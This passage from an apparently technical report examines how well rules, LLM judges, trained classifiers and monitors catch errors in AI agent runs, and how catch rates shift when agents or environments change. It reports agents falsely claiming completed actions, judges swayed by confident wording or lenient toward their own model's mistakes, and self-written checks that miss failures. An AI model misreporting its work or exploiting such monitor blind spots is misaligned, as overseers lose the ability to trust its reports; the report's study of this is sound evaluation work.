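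It is also unclear what the 60.1% measures. If each of the 481 detections matched a different labelled error, the detectors found 57% of the errors, and Nikulainen doesn't explain the difference. "Joint accuracy" would normally mean that a detector had to get two things right at once, presumably the type of error and its location. Whether Pisama's rules had to meet the same standard as the language models matters for the comparison, because establishing that a trace contains a loop is much easier than naming the step where the loop begins.

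The absence of false positives is harder to accept without more detail. TRAIL's traces contain 1,987 spans, each recording one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. Of these, 575 contain an error, so a detector could raise a false alarm on the other 1,412. Nikulainen doesn't explain how the test treated flags on those spans. If the test counted a detection as correct whenever the trace contained an error of the right type, the rules would have had little opportunity to produce a false positive.

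Nikulainen's results were weaker on other datasets, where 57 detectors had a mean precision of 0.81 on 8,051 entries. For the average detector, about one flag in five was wrong. Nikulainen also acknowledges that the rules missed about 40% of the errors in TRAIL and would miss new kinds of failure that fit none of the patterns.

The rules' misses seem to be concentrated in certain types of error. Nikulainen lists F1 scores for six of TRAIL's 21 categories. If precision was 100%, as claimed, the rules caught 71% of the errors in the lowest-scoring of these six and more in the other five. For the overall figure to be about 60%, they must have done considerably worse on the remaining 15. Ghafouri's table shows the same uneven pattern, but it includes the weak categories, which Nikulainen leaves out.

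The claim may still be true. The code is public, so someone else could run the detectors on all the spans, count the flags on error-free spans, and score the language models in the same way. Until then, the result is reasonable evidence that simple rules can find some kinds of error in traces, but the figures of 60.1% and zero shouldn't go into a calculation about a deployed agent.

### Catch rates outside test environments

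None of these studies measured a catch rate on requests from real users. Ghafouri's agents worked on a simulated record system and Dubey's on generated tasks with mock tools. The programming agents and the TRAIL traces come from benchmarks, which use fixed tasks with known answers. Real requests are messier. For example, a customer who changes his mind halfway through a refund can lead a competent agent to take steps that a rule would reject.

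The programming benchmarks also show how much error rates can differ between tests and production. SWE-agent failed 84% of its runs, and a company would be unlikely to release an agent that fails that often to customers. Even if the monitor with the 95.5% catch rate still caught failures and flagged successes at the same rates, at an error rate of 5% it would flag about 85% of all runs, and fewer than 6% of the flagged runs would be failures.

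## Do language-model judges and trained classifiers catch more?

An LLM judge or a trained classifier can flag an error that nobody wrote a rule for, such as the courier the refund agent invented, so either might catch much of what rules miss. The results are mixed. Ghafouri's panel of judges caught more of the seeded clinical faults than the rule checker did, but the judges Advani tested on agents' own failures did little better than guessing. Much of the difference seems to come from what a judge can read and what it can compare the run with.

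### How each one reaches a verdict

An LLM judge receives a prompt containing the task, some or all of the trace, and a question. The prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges, instructs the model to be impartial, look for errors and inconsistencies, explain its reasoning, and end with a verdict of true or false. Some prompts also include a request for a confidence, so a team can rank the runs. In Advani's scoring, a run judged "not completed" with a confidence of 0.9 gets a failure score of 0.9, and a run judged "completed" with the same confidence gets 0.1. A judge needs no training on a company's own runs, so a team can use one from the first day.

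A trained classifier needs labelled runs, but nobody has to explain what was wrong with them. Advani's simplest classifier counts the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a run, gives rare terms more weight, and calculates

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x is the weighted count of one term. Training sets the constant b and the weights w so that runs labelled wrong get high probabilities and correct runs get low ones. If "successfully" is more common in wrong runs than in correct ones, it tends to get a positive weight. The classifier doesn't check whether a refund exists, so it works only if wrong runs are worded differently from correct ones. Advani also trained XGBoost, which combines 300 small decision trees over the same counts, and DeBERTa, a language model with 184 million parameters.

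The XGBoost classifier takes 1.19 milliseconds per run on an ordinary processor, and a judge takes about four seconds. For the refund agent's 10,000 monthly runs, that comes to 12 seconds for the classifier and 11 hours for the judge, although the judge's calls can run in parallel. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of judges built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A judge that read only the reply cost $0.02 per run, and one that read the whole trace cost $0.26, which would come to $2,600 a month for the refund agent. Human annotators cost far more. Those who worked on *TRAIL* received $12.66 per trace and spent 30 to 40 minutes on each. Training a classifier also requires people to label enough runs first.

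### How often agents report false success

Advani took 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, in which eight families of models served simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. The benchmark's check of the final state marked 1,730 of these runs as failures. Advani used text patterns to sort the failures by their closing message. A run counted as a false success if the message claimed a completed action ("has been refunded") and contained no admission of failure or handoff ("I cannot"). It counted as an honest failure if the message contained an admission or handoff and claimed no completed action. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous runs. In a human check of 200 runs, the labels matched those from the patterns 91.5% of the time.

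False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail domains, or about one run in ten, but only 3% in telecom. The simulated telecom customer can check the system independently, which may discourage false claims, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because there is only one such domain and it has 15 cases. The share also varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose recorded reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

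The labels show that the agent claimed to have done something and that the final state was wrong, but not that the claim was false. If an agent was supposed to cancel two orders, cancelled one and truthfully reported that cancellation, it would get the same label as an agent that cancelled neither but claimed it had.

For a second test, Advani used AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated email, payment and shopping apps. Some of these agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so the label doesn't depend on their wording. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, agents had recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%).

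### No judge above 0.65

Five models judged a sample of about 95 false successes and 105 correct runs from τ²-bench, under several prompts. The table gives the AUROC for separating the two groups, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Judge | Full trace | Closing message removed | All agent text removed | Checklist | Turn by turn | Expected actions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
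| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 | – |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 | – |

The XGBoost classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data, and the other two classifiers did about as well. With so few runs, the best judge's true AUROC could be from about 0.56 to 0.72, but even the top of that range is clearly below 0.83.

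Part of the gap may come from how Advani chose the runs. Every false success had to contain a confident claim and no refusal, but correct runs did not have to meet either condition. On τ²-bench, refusing a request is sometimes the right answer. A classifier can therefore gain by learning that refusals are never false successes, while a judge asked whether the agent "successfully complete[d] the user's task" may mark a correct refusal as a failure. Advani checked whether the classifier was only reproducing his text patterns, and found that it scored almost as well on text without the closing message (0.92 against 0.93, with some tasks shared between training and testing). But the earlier messages can also show that a run is heading for a refusal, so the classifier could still be gaining in this way. A fairer test would include only correct runs that also end with a confident claim.

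The AppWorld result is not evidence that judges fail, although it looks even worse for them, with an AUROC of 0.95 for the classifier and 0.54 for the best judge. All the runs in this test had failed, so the right answer to "did the agent complete its task?" was always no. A perfect judge would give every run the same score and get an AUROC of 0.5. The classifier was predicting whether a failed agent would record "success" or "fail", which a monitor could read from the database. A monitor needs to separate false claims of success from true ones. The two kinds of agent in this test also produced about 590 runs in which "success" was true, but Advani didn't use them.

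### Does the classifier really catch five times as many?

Advani's most striking comparison is that when each detector flags 10% of runs, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge catches 13%. The precision figures show that the two detectors worked on very different mixes of runs. The flag rate times the precision is the share of all runs that are wrong and flagged, and dividing this by the catch rate gives the error rate:

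```
classifier    0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72  ≈  7%
best judge    0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13  ≈ 45%
```

These error rates fit the study's design. False successes make up 7% of the full set (616, against 8,146 correct runs) but about half of the judges' sample. If 45% of runs are wrong and a judge may flag only 10% of runs, even a perfect judge can catch no more than 22% of the errors. Advani's appendix doesn't mention the difference in error share between the sample and the full set.

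False-alarm rates allow a better comparison because they don't depend on the proportion of outputs that are wrong. The rates in this table are derived from Advani's catch rates and precision.

| Runs flagged | Classifier: catch rate | Classifier: false-alarm rate | Judge: catch rate | Judge: false-alarm rate | Highest catch rate possible for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 1.5% | 6% | 4% | 11% |
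| 10% | 72% | 5% | 13% | 8% | 22% |
| 20% | 89% | 15% | 25% | 16% | 45% |

The classifier still catches far more errors than the judge. If the judge had flagged 10% of a set in which 7% of outputs were wrong, it would have caught about 16% of the errors, only slightly more than 13%.

The 72% is probably too high for new tasks, though. The classifier's catch rates and false-alarm rates in the table imply an AUROC of at least 0.9, which is well above its 0.83 on new tasks but consistent with the 0.94 it reached when the same tasks appeared in training and testing. If the scores of wrong and correct runs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.94 gives catch rates of about 51%, 72% and 88% at the three flag rates, almost exactly the reported figures. Under the same assumption, an AUROC of 0.83 gives a catch rate of about 45% when the classifier flags 10% of runs. So on new tasks the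 classifier would probably catch two to three times as many false successes as the judge, rather than five times as many.

The two also miss different runs. A weighted average of their scores raised the AUROC only slightly, from 0.834 to 0.855, and the detector then needs a model call for every run.

### Do judges believe a confident agent?

Advani attributes the judges' poor results to the influence of confident closing messages. He compared the judges' scores for failed runs that claimed success with their scores for failed runs that admitted failure. A judge that scored only the outcome would score both groups alike, for an AUROC of 0.5. The actual values were between 0.18 and 0.30, so the judges usually rated the runs that admitted failure as more likely to have failed. This is good evidence that an agent's wording affects the verdict.

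The wording can't be the whole explanation, because hiding it helped so little. Without the closing message, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 0.58 to 0.64, but DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse. Even without any of the agent's text, no judge exceeded 0.61. Advani also had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of honest failures as confident claims of success, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on only 11 of 45. The classifier also did poorly on this test. A failed run with a confident claim is a false success by Advani's definition, but the classifier changed its verdict to false success on only 10 of 50.

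The judges may also have had no standard to check the run against. The printed prompts are for judging whether the task was complete and include no company policy, so a judge might have had no way to determine that a refund should have been €85. The strongest evidence against this explanation is the last column of the table, where the judges received the expected actions and still did badly. That may be because Advani cut tool results to 300 characters when he converted runs to text. If the judges were given this shortened version, it may have been missing records they needed.

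### Giving a judge better evidence

Advani's judges are models from 2024 and 2025. Sanayei and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in several judges that read different parts of a run. They seeded 13 kinds of fault into runs of a simulated personal assistant and paired each of the 637 faulty runs with a clean one from the same task. They gave each judge written criteria to check, such as whether a saved total matched the account data.

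| What the judge reads besides the reply | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination | Paired discrimination on writes that changed nothing | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 68% | −17 points | – | $0.02 |
| Full trace | 84% | 13% | 71 points | −20 points | $0.26 |
| Final state and full trace | 74% | 7% | 67 points | −10 points | $0.99 |
| Changes in the state | 58% | 50% | 8 points | 100 points | $0.24 |
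| Final state and trace, with each claim verified | 97% | 2% | 95 points | 100 points | $0.21 |

Judges do far better when they can read the trace, which fits the failure of Mohammadi's reply-only judge on faults that left the reply unchanged. But the trace isn't enough when an agent tries to save something and the system doesn't change. On these faults, which are the closest to a refund that the agent announces but never makes, the judge that read the trace flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. Access to the final state didn't fix this by itself. In Sauron, the judge in the last row, one model collects claims from the trace and the state, and a separate step checks each claim against its source before it can count towards a verdict.

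Sanayei and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, built Sauron and ran the competing judges themselves, so an independent test would be useful. They also compared the judges with human labels on 100 runs by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. Sauron found 97% of the unmet criteria, with a precision of 94%. People marked roughly 30% of the criteria as unmet, so these figures imply that Sauron wrongly flagged about 2.7% of the criteria that were met. Each run had about 26 criteria. If the false flags were spread evenly, about half of all fully correct runs would get at least one. A team that wants one verdict per run would therefore need a more lenient rule than failing a run for any flagged criterion.

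The newer model alone doesn't explain the better results. Sanayei and colleagues tried eight models, and the judge that read only the reply never exceeded an F1 score of 0.70 on the human-labelled runs. It scored 0.65 with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.96 for Sauron. They didn't run their judges on Advani's failures, so it is unknown how much a current model would improve on 0.64 there.

### Faults that agents produce themselves

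Seeded faults are probably easier for judges to catch than an agent's own mistakes. Mohammadi's step-checking judge, for example, caught most of the seeded early stops but missed more than half of the natural ones. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) categorizes the failed phone tasks that judges accepted. In some, the final screen merely resembled the right one. In others, the agent had done only part of the task or missed a condition such as "nearest" or "cheapest".

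Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found an even weaker judge on natural failures. They collected 660 runs on τ-bench, of which 596 failed, mostly because the agent gave up and passed the customer to a person. A judge built on Mistral-24B, a small open model, called 99% of the runs failures, and its confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.43. A correct run can also end in a handoff, so the judge had little to go on unless it knew what the final database should contain. They tested only this model with one prompt, so the result is weak evidence of how a stronger judge would do.

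Counting the steps in a run gave an AUROC of 0.72 on the same data, because failed runs tended to be longer. Any classifier should beat that figure before a team pays for it. Naagarajan and Streif reached 0.79 with a detector that needs no labelled failures. It records the agent model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes before each action, and measures how far they are from those of successful runs. A company that uses a closed model through an API can't do this, because it doesn't have access to the activations. The detector's AUROC was only 0.62 on the 73 failures in which no tool had reported an error.

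### Errors that leave nothing to read

Judges appear to have particular trouble with omissions, such as a skipped eligibility check or a missing refund. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied this in clinical notes that AI systems write from recorded consultations. The researchers made pairs of notes that differed by one error. In 298 pairs the faulty note left out a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it contained something added or altered.

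They then measured how often a judge scored the faulty note below the correct one, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 50%. Eight judge designs got 79% to 94% of the pairs right when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. In production, a judge has no correct copy to compare the note with. The best of the eight designs flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of correct ones, too small a difference to be of much use. Asking the judge eight times, rewording the prompt and having a program optimise it didn't solve the problem.

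Fox and colleagues suggest that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model no text to examine. They got better results by having the model first list the facts established in the consultation and then check whether each was in the note. One version, which used separate model calls for the list and the checks, flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of correct notes. Another did everything in a single call and flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both missed most omissions, and the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the results. Even without a list, a judge from a second model family also did better, flagging about 20% of omissions with few false alarms, so the weakness on omissions varies between models. People may not share it, since physicians in a study Fox and colleagues cite caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and other errors when reviewing AI-drafted messages.

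This helps explain why Mohammadi's step-checking judge and Ghafouri's panel did well on skipped steps. Mohammadi's judge had a written procedure, so it could check for each required step. Advani's prompt also made the judge go through the run turn by turn, but the prompt listed only what the agent had done. A refund team could list everything the customer asked for and have a judge look for a record of each item.

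### Finding the error in a long trace

Judges also have difficulty with long traces. *TRAIL*, the benchmark used in the comparison with Pisama's rules, asks a judge to name each error's type and the operation where it occurred. Its programming traces average more than 600,000 tokens (pieces of words), and some were too long for three of the eight models in the original 2025 test. Accuracy also fell as traces got longer.

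Sanayei and colleagues reran the benchmark with GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows the share of labelled errors for which a judge gave both the right type and location. The 2026 scores use a slightly adjusted method of matching locations.

| Judge | Research traces | Programming traces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace in one prompt (2025) | 18% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, whole trace in one prompt (2026) | 22% | 4% |
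| GPT-5.6 Sol in Sauron (2026) | 44% | 10% |

Using a newer model barely improved the score when it read the whole trace at once, but searching the trace in small parts doubled the score. Sauron's result over all 148 traces is about 37%, so the 11.9% that Nikulainen gave for the best language model is out of date. The run cost $841, or $5.68 per trace, a little under half of what the human annotators received.

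Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, report higher scores of 62% and 64% for a system from their company, Deepchecks, which has GPT-5.4 judge each operation separately. These scores are not comparable with Sauron's because they measure a kind of precision, the share of reported errors that match a labelled one, so a system could score well while missing most errors. Their comparison still supports judging traces in parts, since GPT-5.4 scored only 15% and 1% on the same measure when it read whole traces, even after they left out traces too long for it.

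These scores are weak evidence about false alarms, because the annotators found an error in all but four of the 148 traces. Many of the labelled errors are also minor. Formatting mistakes and ignored instructions make up 42% of them, and an agent can give the user the right answer despite either one.

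## Does a measured catch rate hold when the agent or its environment changes?

A measured catch rate is specific to the detector, the agent, the mix of tasks and the date, because it is an average over the errors the agent made during the measurement. If the agent later makes different kinds of errors, the catch rate can change even if the detector stays the same.

Repairing the agent can lower a detector's catch rate. In the refund example, the rule flags 300 of 500 wrong runs. Suppose the team reads those 300 and improves the prompt, which eliminates 240 of the errors. The agent now makes 260 errors a month and the rule catches 60 of them, so its catch rate has fallen from 60% to 23%. The rule hasn't changed, but most of the remaining errors are ones it never caught. A team that still assumed a 60% catch rate would estimate from the 60 correct flags that there were only 100 wrong runs.

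### What can change around a detector

Switching to a better model can make errors harder to catch. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models answer questions in maths, general knowledge and reasoning, then had the same models judge the answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when a stronger model had written them. Question difficulty doesn't seem to be the reason, since it had no consistent effect on that share. The judges also accepted slightly more of the stronger models' correct answers, so a team tracking only false alarms would have thought its judge was improving. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the verifiers used in training language models, cites a verifier whose catch rate fell from 68% to 17% as the answering model got stronger. These results come from questions with known answers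 rather than agent runs, but a team that upgrades its agent and keeps its judge could have the same problem.

Judges also tend to accept their own model's mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. Each model's odds of accepting its own errors were 2.3 to 8.5 times its odds of accepting other models' errors. A judge that caught 80% of other models' errors would catch 63% of its own at the low end of this range and 32% at the high end. The catch rate will therefore probably fall if a team moves its agent to the model its judge runs on. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that anyone measuring a verifier's misses must use errors made by the model it checks, not synthetic errors or another model's.

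A change in the users can matter as much as a change in the agent. One of Naagarajan and Streif's detectors compares the agent's messages with those in successful runs. Its AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when they used an open model instead of GPT-4o to play the customer. The detector read only the agent's messages, so the agent evidently wrote differently to a different customer. The 0.805 is based on only 21 successful runs and could be off by about 0.1 in either direction, which is too little to explain the drop. A detector based on the agent model's activations did about as well with either customer.

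Tools and prompts can change too. If the payment tool starts reporting refunds in cents, a rule that compares amounts will flag every refund, and someone will notice within hours. If the policy tool starts returning a fee of 0% for every item, the recomputation rule will miss the error, just as it did when the agent read the toaster's policy. If a new prompt lets the agent offer store credit, the agent can make errors that no existing rule covers.

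### Checks that missed failures after a change

In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) deliberately changed the environment and counted what existing checks missed. The agents in their study write programs that carry out a task without calling a model at each step. An agent runs its program, studies the failures and revises the code, and a new version is kept only if it performs the task better.

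In some program formats, the agent must also state what its rules assume and write a check for each assumption. The check runs at every step and can confirm the assumption, contradict it or be inconclusive. In most domains, it raises an alarm after at least three contradictions, provided they outnumber the confirmations. The process does not reward an agent for writing checks that detect failures.

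Some programs played the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo or the survival game Craftax. Others added and removed servers for a simulated online service ("service autoscaling") or compiled a daily report from the simulated apps in AppWorld. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, wrote the programs used for the main results, and Claude Code and five open models wrote programs for parts of the study.

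The researchers froze each program and then changed one regularity in its environment. In Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, one change made the divers swim away from it. In the online service, new servers took 15 minutes to start instead of three. In AppWorld, a payment app swapped the sender and the receiver in its lists. Separate Codex sessions, which had seen neither the programs nor their results, wrote all but nine of the changes. A program counted as failing if it kept less than half of its original performance over ten episodes, and a detector missed the failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than half of those episodes.

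The table pools the programs that had checks and whose authors received the standard instructions. It also shows two detectors that the agents did not write, an outcome rule and a general monitor. The outcome rule raises an alarm when successes, such as rescues, fall below half of the program's normal average. The general monitor learns the usual ranges of many recorded statistics from 20 normal runs and raises an alarm when a statistic falls outside its range. The outcome rule's figures for Seaquest and autoscaling are calculated from results for separate groups of programs.

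| Domain | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | 95% interval | Missed by the outcome rule | Missed by the general monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 201 | 63% | 40–83% | about 4% | 2% |
| Kangaroo | 26 | 50% | 8–100% | 9% (of 22) | 19% |
| Service autoscaling | 107 | 64% | 44–83% | about 6% | 5% |
| AppWorld | 415 | 84% | 73–93% | not available | 60% |

The checks' catch rates were 37% in Seaquest, 36% in autoscaling and 16% in AppWorld. In Craftax, the checks in Codex's programs caught all eight failures. The intervals are wide because each domain had few changes, and only the AppWorld results clearly show that the checks missed more than half of the failures. The study shows how checks perform on failures that a change causes, but it has no catch rate from before the changes, so it can't show how far a known rate falls.

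The outcome rule's low miss rate is unsurprising, because the rule is almost identical to the study's definition of a failure. But the low rate shows how little the agents' checks achieved, since any agent could have written the same rule in a line of code. AppWorld has no such rule because a program there can't check whether its report is correct. Similarly, the refund agent can count the refunds it has issued, but not how many of them were correct.

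A correct check can still miss a failure, as one did in a Seaquest program. It tested the assumption that "overlapping a visible diver adds one carried diver while below capacity." When the divers began to swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check had nothing to test and gave no verdict. Rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to zero, but there was no alarm in any of the ten episodes.

It therefore helps to record how often a check applies as well as how often it fails. In Seaquest, alarms based on unusual numbers of contradictions missed 61% of the failures. Alarms that also used unusual numbers of confirmations missed 15%, with false alarms in about 4% of normal episodes. The researchers had chosen these settings on the same data, but with the settings fixed, the method missed 11% to 20% of the failures in other groups of Codex programs and 48% in the other models' autoscaling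 programs. A refund team could count how often its claim/database rule finds a refund claim to look up. If that count halves after a model upgrade while the number of refunds stays the same, the new model is probably wording its replies differently.

### The false alarms that come with catching more

More sensitive checks miss fewer failures but raise false alarms in most normal episodes. In Seaquest, the checks missed about half of failures and raised alarms in 21% of normal episodes. If one contradiction had been enough for an alarm, regardless of the confirmations, they would have missed 11% of failures but raised alarms in 79% of normal episodes. When the researchers asked Codex for a monitor that recorded every kind of object and the range of every number, that monitor missed no failures but raised alarms in 99.8% of normal episodes.

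In Seaquest, Kangaroo and autoscaling, the general monitor rarely raised an alarm when the environment was unchanged. After a harmless change, though, it raised an alarm for 52% to 69% of the Codex programs that still worked, compared with at most 11% for the outcome rule. In Seaquest after a change, 36% of the general monitor's alarms pointed to a real failure, compared with 82% of the outcome rule's.

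Explaining what the checks were for worked much better, at least for Codex. Cao, Deng and Kersting added a paragraph telling the agent that nobody would be watching and that only a failed check could call it back to make repairs. The share of failures missed by new Codex programs fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. False alarms in normal Seaquest episodes rose only from 6% to 10%. Every Seaquest program written with this paragraph checked that rescues kept happening within a time limit. Without these checks, the programs would still have missed 70% of failures. The AppWorld programs compared the results of independent calls that should agree. Three open models that received the same paragraph still missed 84% to 100% of their AppWorld failures.

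The missed failures did harm mainly because nothing called the agent to repair them. When the researchers called Codex without telling it what had changed, it repaired 161 of the 169 failures that had raised no alarm. They also replayed ten-day Seaquest deployments in which the environment changed before the fourth day. The programs achieved 35% of their normal results if nothing called the agent, 46% if their own checks called it, and 81% if the general monitor did.

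### Moving a detector to another model or domain

Dubey tested the effect of changing the agent's model. A statistical monitor that had learned from healthy runs of Qwen2.5 7B was no better than guessing on runs of Llama 3.1 8B, although the tasks, tools and seeded faults were the same. Its AUROC was 0.527, and it raised alarms on 75% of healthy Llama runs. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs raised its AUROC to 0.885.

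The deterministic checks worked on both agents without recalibration, but their catch rate depended on which mistakes each model made. They caught all 110 of the Llama agent's failures, compared with 93% of the Qwen agent's failures on the same 120 tasks, or 54% without the required-call check. They raised no false alarms on the Llama agent's 10 correct runs, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 31%.

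A good AUROC doesn't guarantee that an alarm threshold will carry over. Dubey also tried the monitor on two benchmarks built by other researchers, aiming for false alarms on 5% of healthy runs. The AUROCs were similar, at 0.745 and 0.779, but the monitor caught 4.8% of failures on the first benchmark and 31% of unsafe runs on the second. Most failed runs on the first benchmark ended within three steps of the error, so the monitor had little time to accumulate evidence.

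Advani's classifiers, which learn how false successes are worded, also lost accuracy when tested on different domains or newer models. His simplest classifier had an AUROC of 0.85 on new tasks when trained on all the domains, but about 0.69 when trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for his XGBoost classifier, an AUROC of 0.69 means catching about 26% of false successes when flagging 10% of runs, compared with about 45% at 0.83. Training on runs by 2024 models and testing on runs by 2026 models gave an AUROC of 0.73 at best, although the benchmark had also changed.

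Performance changed little on a new model from the same generation, with an average AUROC of 0.91 for XGBoost. This test was easier because the classifier had been trained on other models' attempts at the same tasks.

Labels from the new domain restored much of the loss, but only for the simplest classifier.

| Labelled runs added per class | Simplest classifier | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
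| 10 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.54 |

Advani thinks XGBoost overfitted to the small number of new examples. The simple classifier's gain may be partly due to repeated tasks, since he doesn't say whether the added runs and the test runs came from different tasks. Finding 100 examples per class can also take a lot of reading. About one run in ten in these domains was a false success, so a team picking runs at random would have to read around 1,000.

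Whether a detector still works after the agent or its environment changes seems to depend mostly on what it compares a run with. Dubey's recomputation rule compares a total with the tool results from the same run, so it still works when the model changes. The monitor and the classifiers compare a new run with patterns from old ones, which may no longer apply. But even a rule that still works keeps its catch rate only if the agent keeps making the same kinds of errors in similar proportions.

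### When and how to measure again

If only the detector has changed, a team can rerun it on saved runs that people have already labelled. This is worth doing after any change to a judge's model, prompt or software, since the flag rates of Mohammadi's judge changed after an update to the software that ran it. If the agent has changed, the team needs to label new runs, because the saved ones contain the old agent's errors.

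The main reasons to label new runs are a new model, a substantial change to the prompt, a new or altered tool, a revised policy, or a new group of customers. Fixing a common error is another reason, as the refund example showed. Some changes come without notice, such as when a supplier alters the data that a tool returns, so the team should also measure on a fixed schedule. A monitor that flags unusual data can help the team decide when to read an extra sample of runs, even if it sometimes reacts to harmless changes, because a false alarm only takes up reading time. Stopping a customer's refund on every such alarm would be a nuisance.

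The catch rate needs to be measured again after a change even if the flag rate stays stable. In one of the AppWorld tests, 16 Codex programs raised no alarms on normal days, when all their reports were correct. After the changes, 112 of the 192 combinations of program and change failed (58%), and the checks flagged about six (3%). Reading the flagged runs doesn't solve this either, because a higher error rate and a lower catch rate can cancel out, as on the refund agent's dashboard.

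The number of runs to label depends on how large a fall in the catch rate the team wants to detect. The table assumes that the old catch rate was exactly 60%, that 5% of runs are wrong, and that the team wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level.

| New catch rate | Wrong runs needed | Random runs to read | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | about 20 | 400 | 33 hours |
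| 40% | about 47 | 940 | 78 hours |
| 50% | about 190 | 3,800 | 317 hours |

If the old rate comes from a sample of similar size, the team needs about twice as many wrong runs from the new agent. But staff who already read every flagged run can sample only the unflagged ones, which reduces the extra reading by roughly 40%. Most teams can therefore detect a collapse in the catch rate but not a fall of ten points. The team also has to read more runs as the agent improves. At an error rate of 2.6%, finding 47 wrong runs means reading about 1,800 runs instead of 940.

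Recalibrating a monitor that learns from normal runs takes fewer examples. Cao, Deng and Kersting's general monitor raised false alarms in 9% of normal Seaquest episodes with five reference runs and in 3% with 20. Someone still has to confirm that the new reference runs are correct, because the monitor will treat any errors in them as normal.

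## What does a measured catch rate change in the design of a guardrail?

Labelling runs takes so long that a team may assume a catch rate instead of measuring it. The assumed rate affects the team's estimate of how many errors its agent makes, which in turn affects whether the team blocks flagged runs, adds a second detector or drops an older check.

### Estimating the error rate from the flags

The refund agent's rule flags 3.95% of runs. A team that knows the catch rate *c* and the false-alarm rate *f* can calculate the error rate *e* from this:

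```
flag rate        =  e × c + (1 − e) × f
flag rate − f    =  e × (c − f)
e                =  (flag rate − f) / (c − f)
```

This formula is the Rogan-Gladen correction from medical screening. According to *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and needs this kind of adjustment. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same formula to estimate failure rates from an LLM judge's flags, assuming the judge does better than guessing.

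With the measured catch rate of 60%, the formula gives the true error rate. With an assumed rate of 90%, it gives a much lower one:

```
measured    (0.0395 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01)  =  5.0%    500 wrong runs, 200 missed
assumed     (0.0395 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01)  =  3.3%    331 wrong runs, 33 missed
```

A team that assumes 90% overlooks about 167 wrong runs a month, although both results fit the 395 flags on the dashboard.

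An error in the false-alarm rate can distort the estimate just as much when few runs are wrong. If the team thought the rule flagged 3% of correct runs instead of 1%, it would estimate an error rate of 1.7%, and if it thought the rule flagged none, it would estimate 6.6%. Staff who read every flag can avoid this problem by dividing the number of correct flags by the catch rate, which here gives 300 / 0.60 = 500 wrong runs.

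*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the catch rate is close to the false-alarm rate. For a detector that catches 6% of errors and flags 4% of correct runs, the denominator is only 0.02. A change of 0.1 percentage points in the flag rate, which could easily be chance, then moves the estimated error rate by five percentage points. The same paper notes that reusing a judge's measured rates on another model assumes the rates stay the same, which is often untrue of agents.

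In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe a case in which the correction can't work. Their agent takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 generated test conversations, the automatic gate flagged nothing, while a human reader confirmed 23 defects. The gate's catch rate for these defects was zero, so it would have flagged nothing however many there were.

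The gate failed because nobody had connected it to the LLM judge that scored every conversation. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125 (57%). But the gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed condition, so the judge's notes had no effect. People didn't check every note, so 57% isn't the judge's catch rate. But the case shows that a team needs to measure the mechanism that acts on a run as well as the detector.

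### A design with an assumed judge

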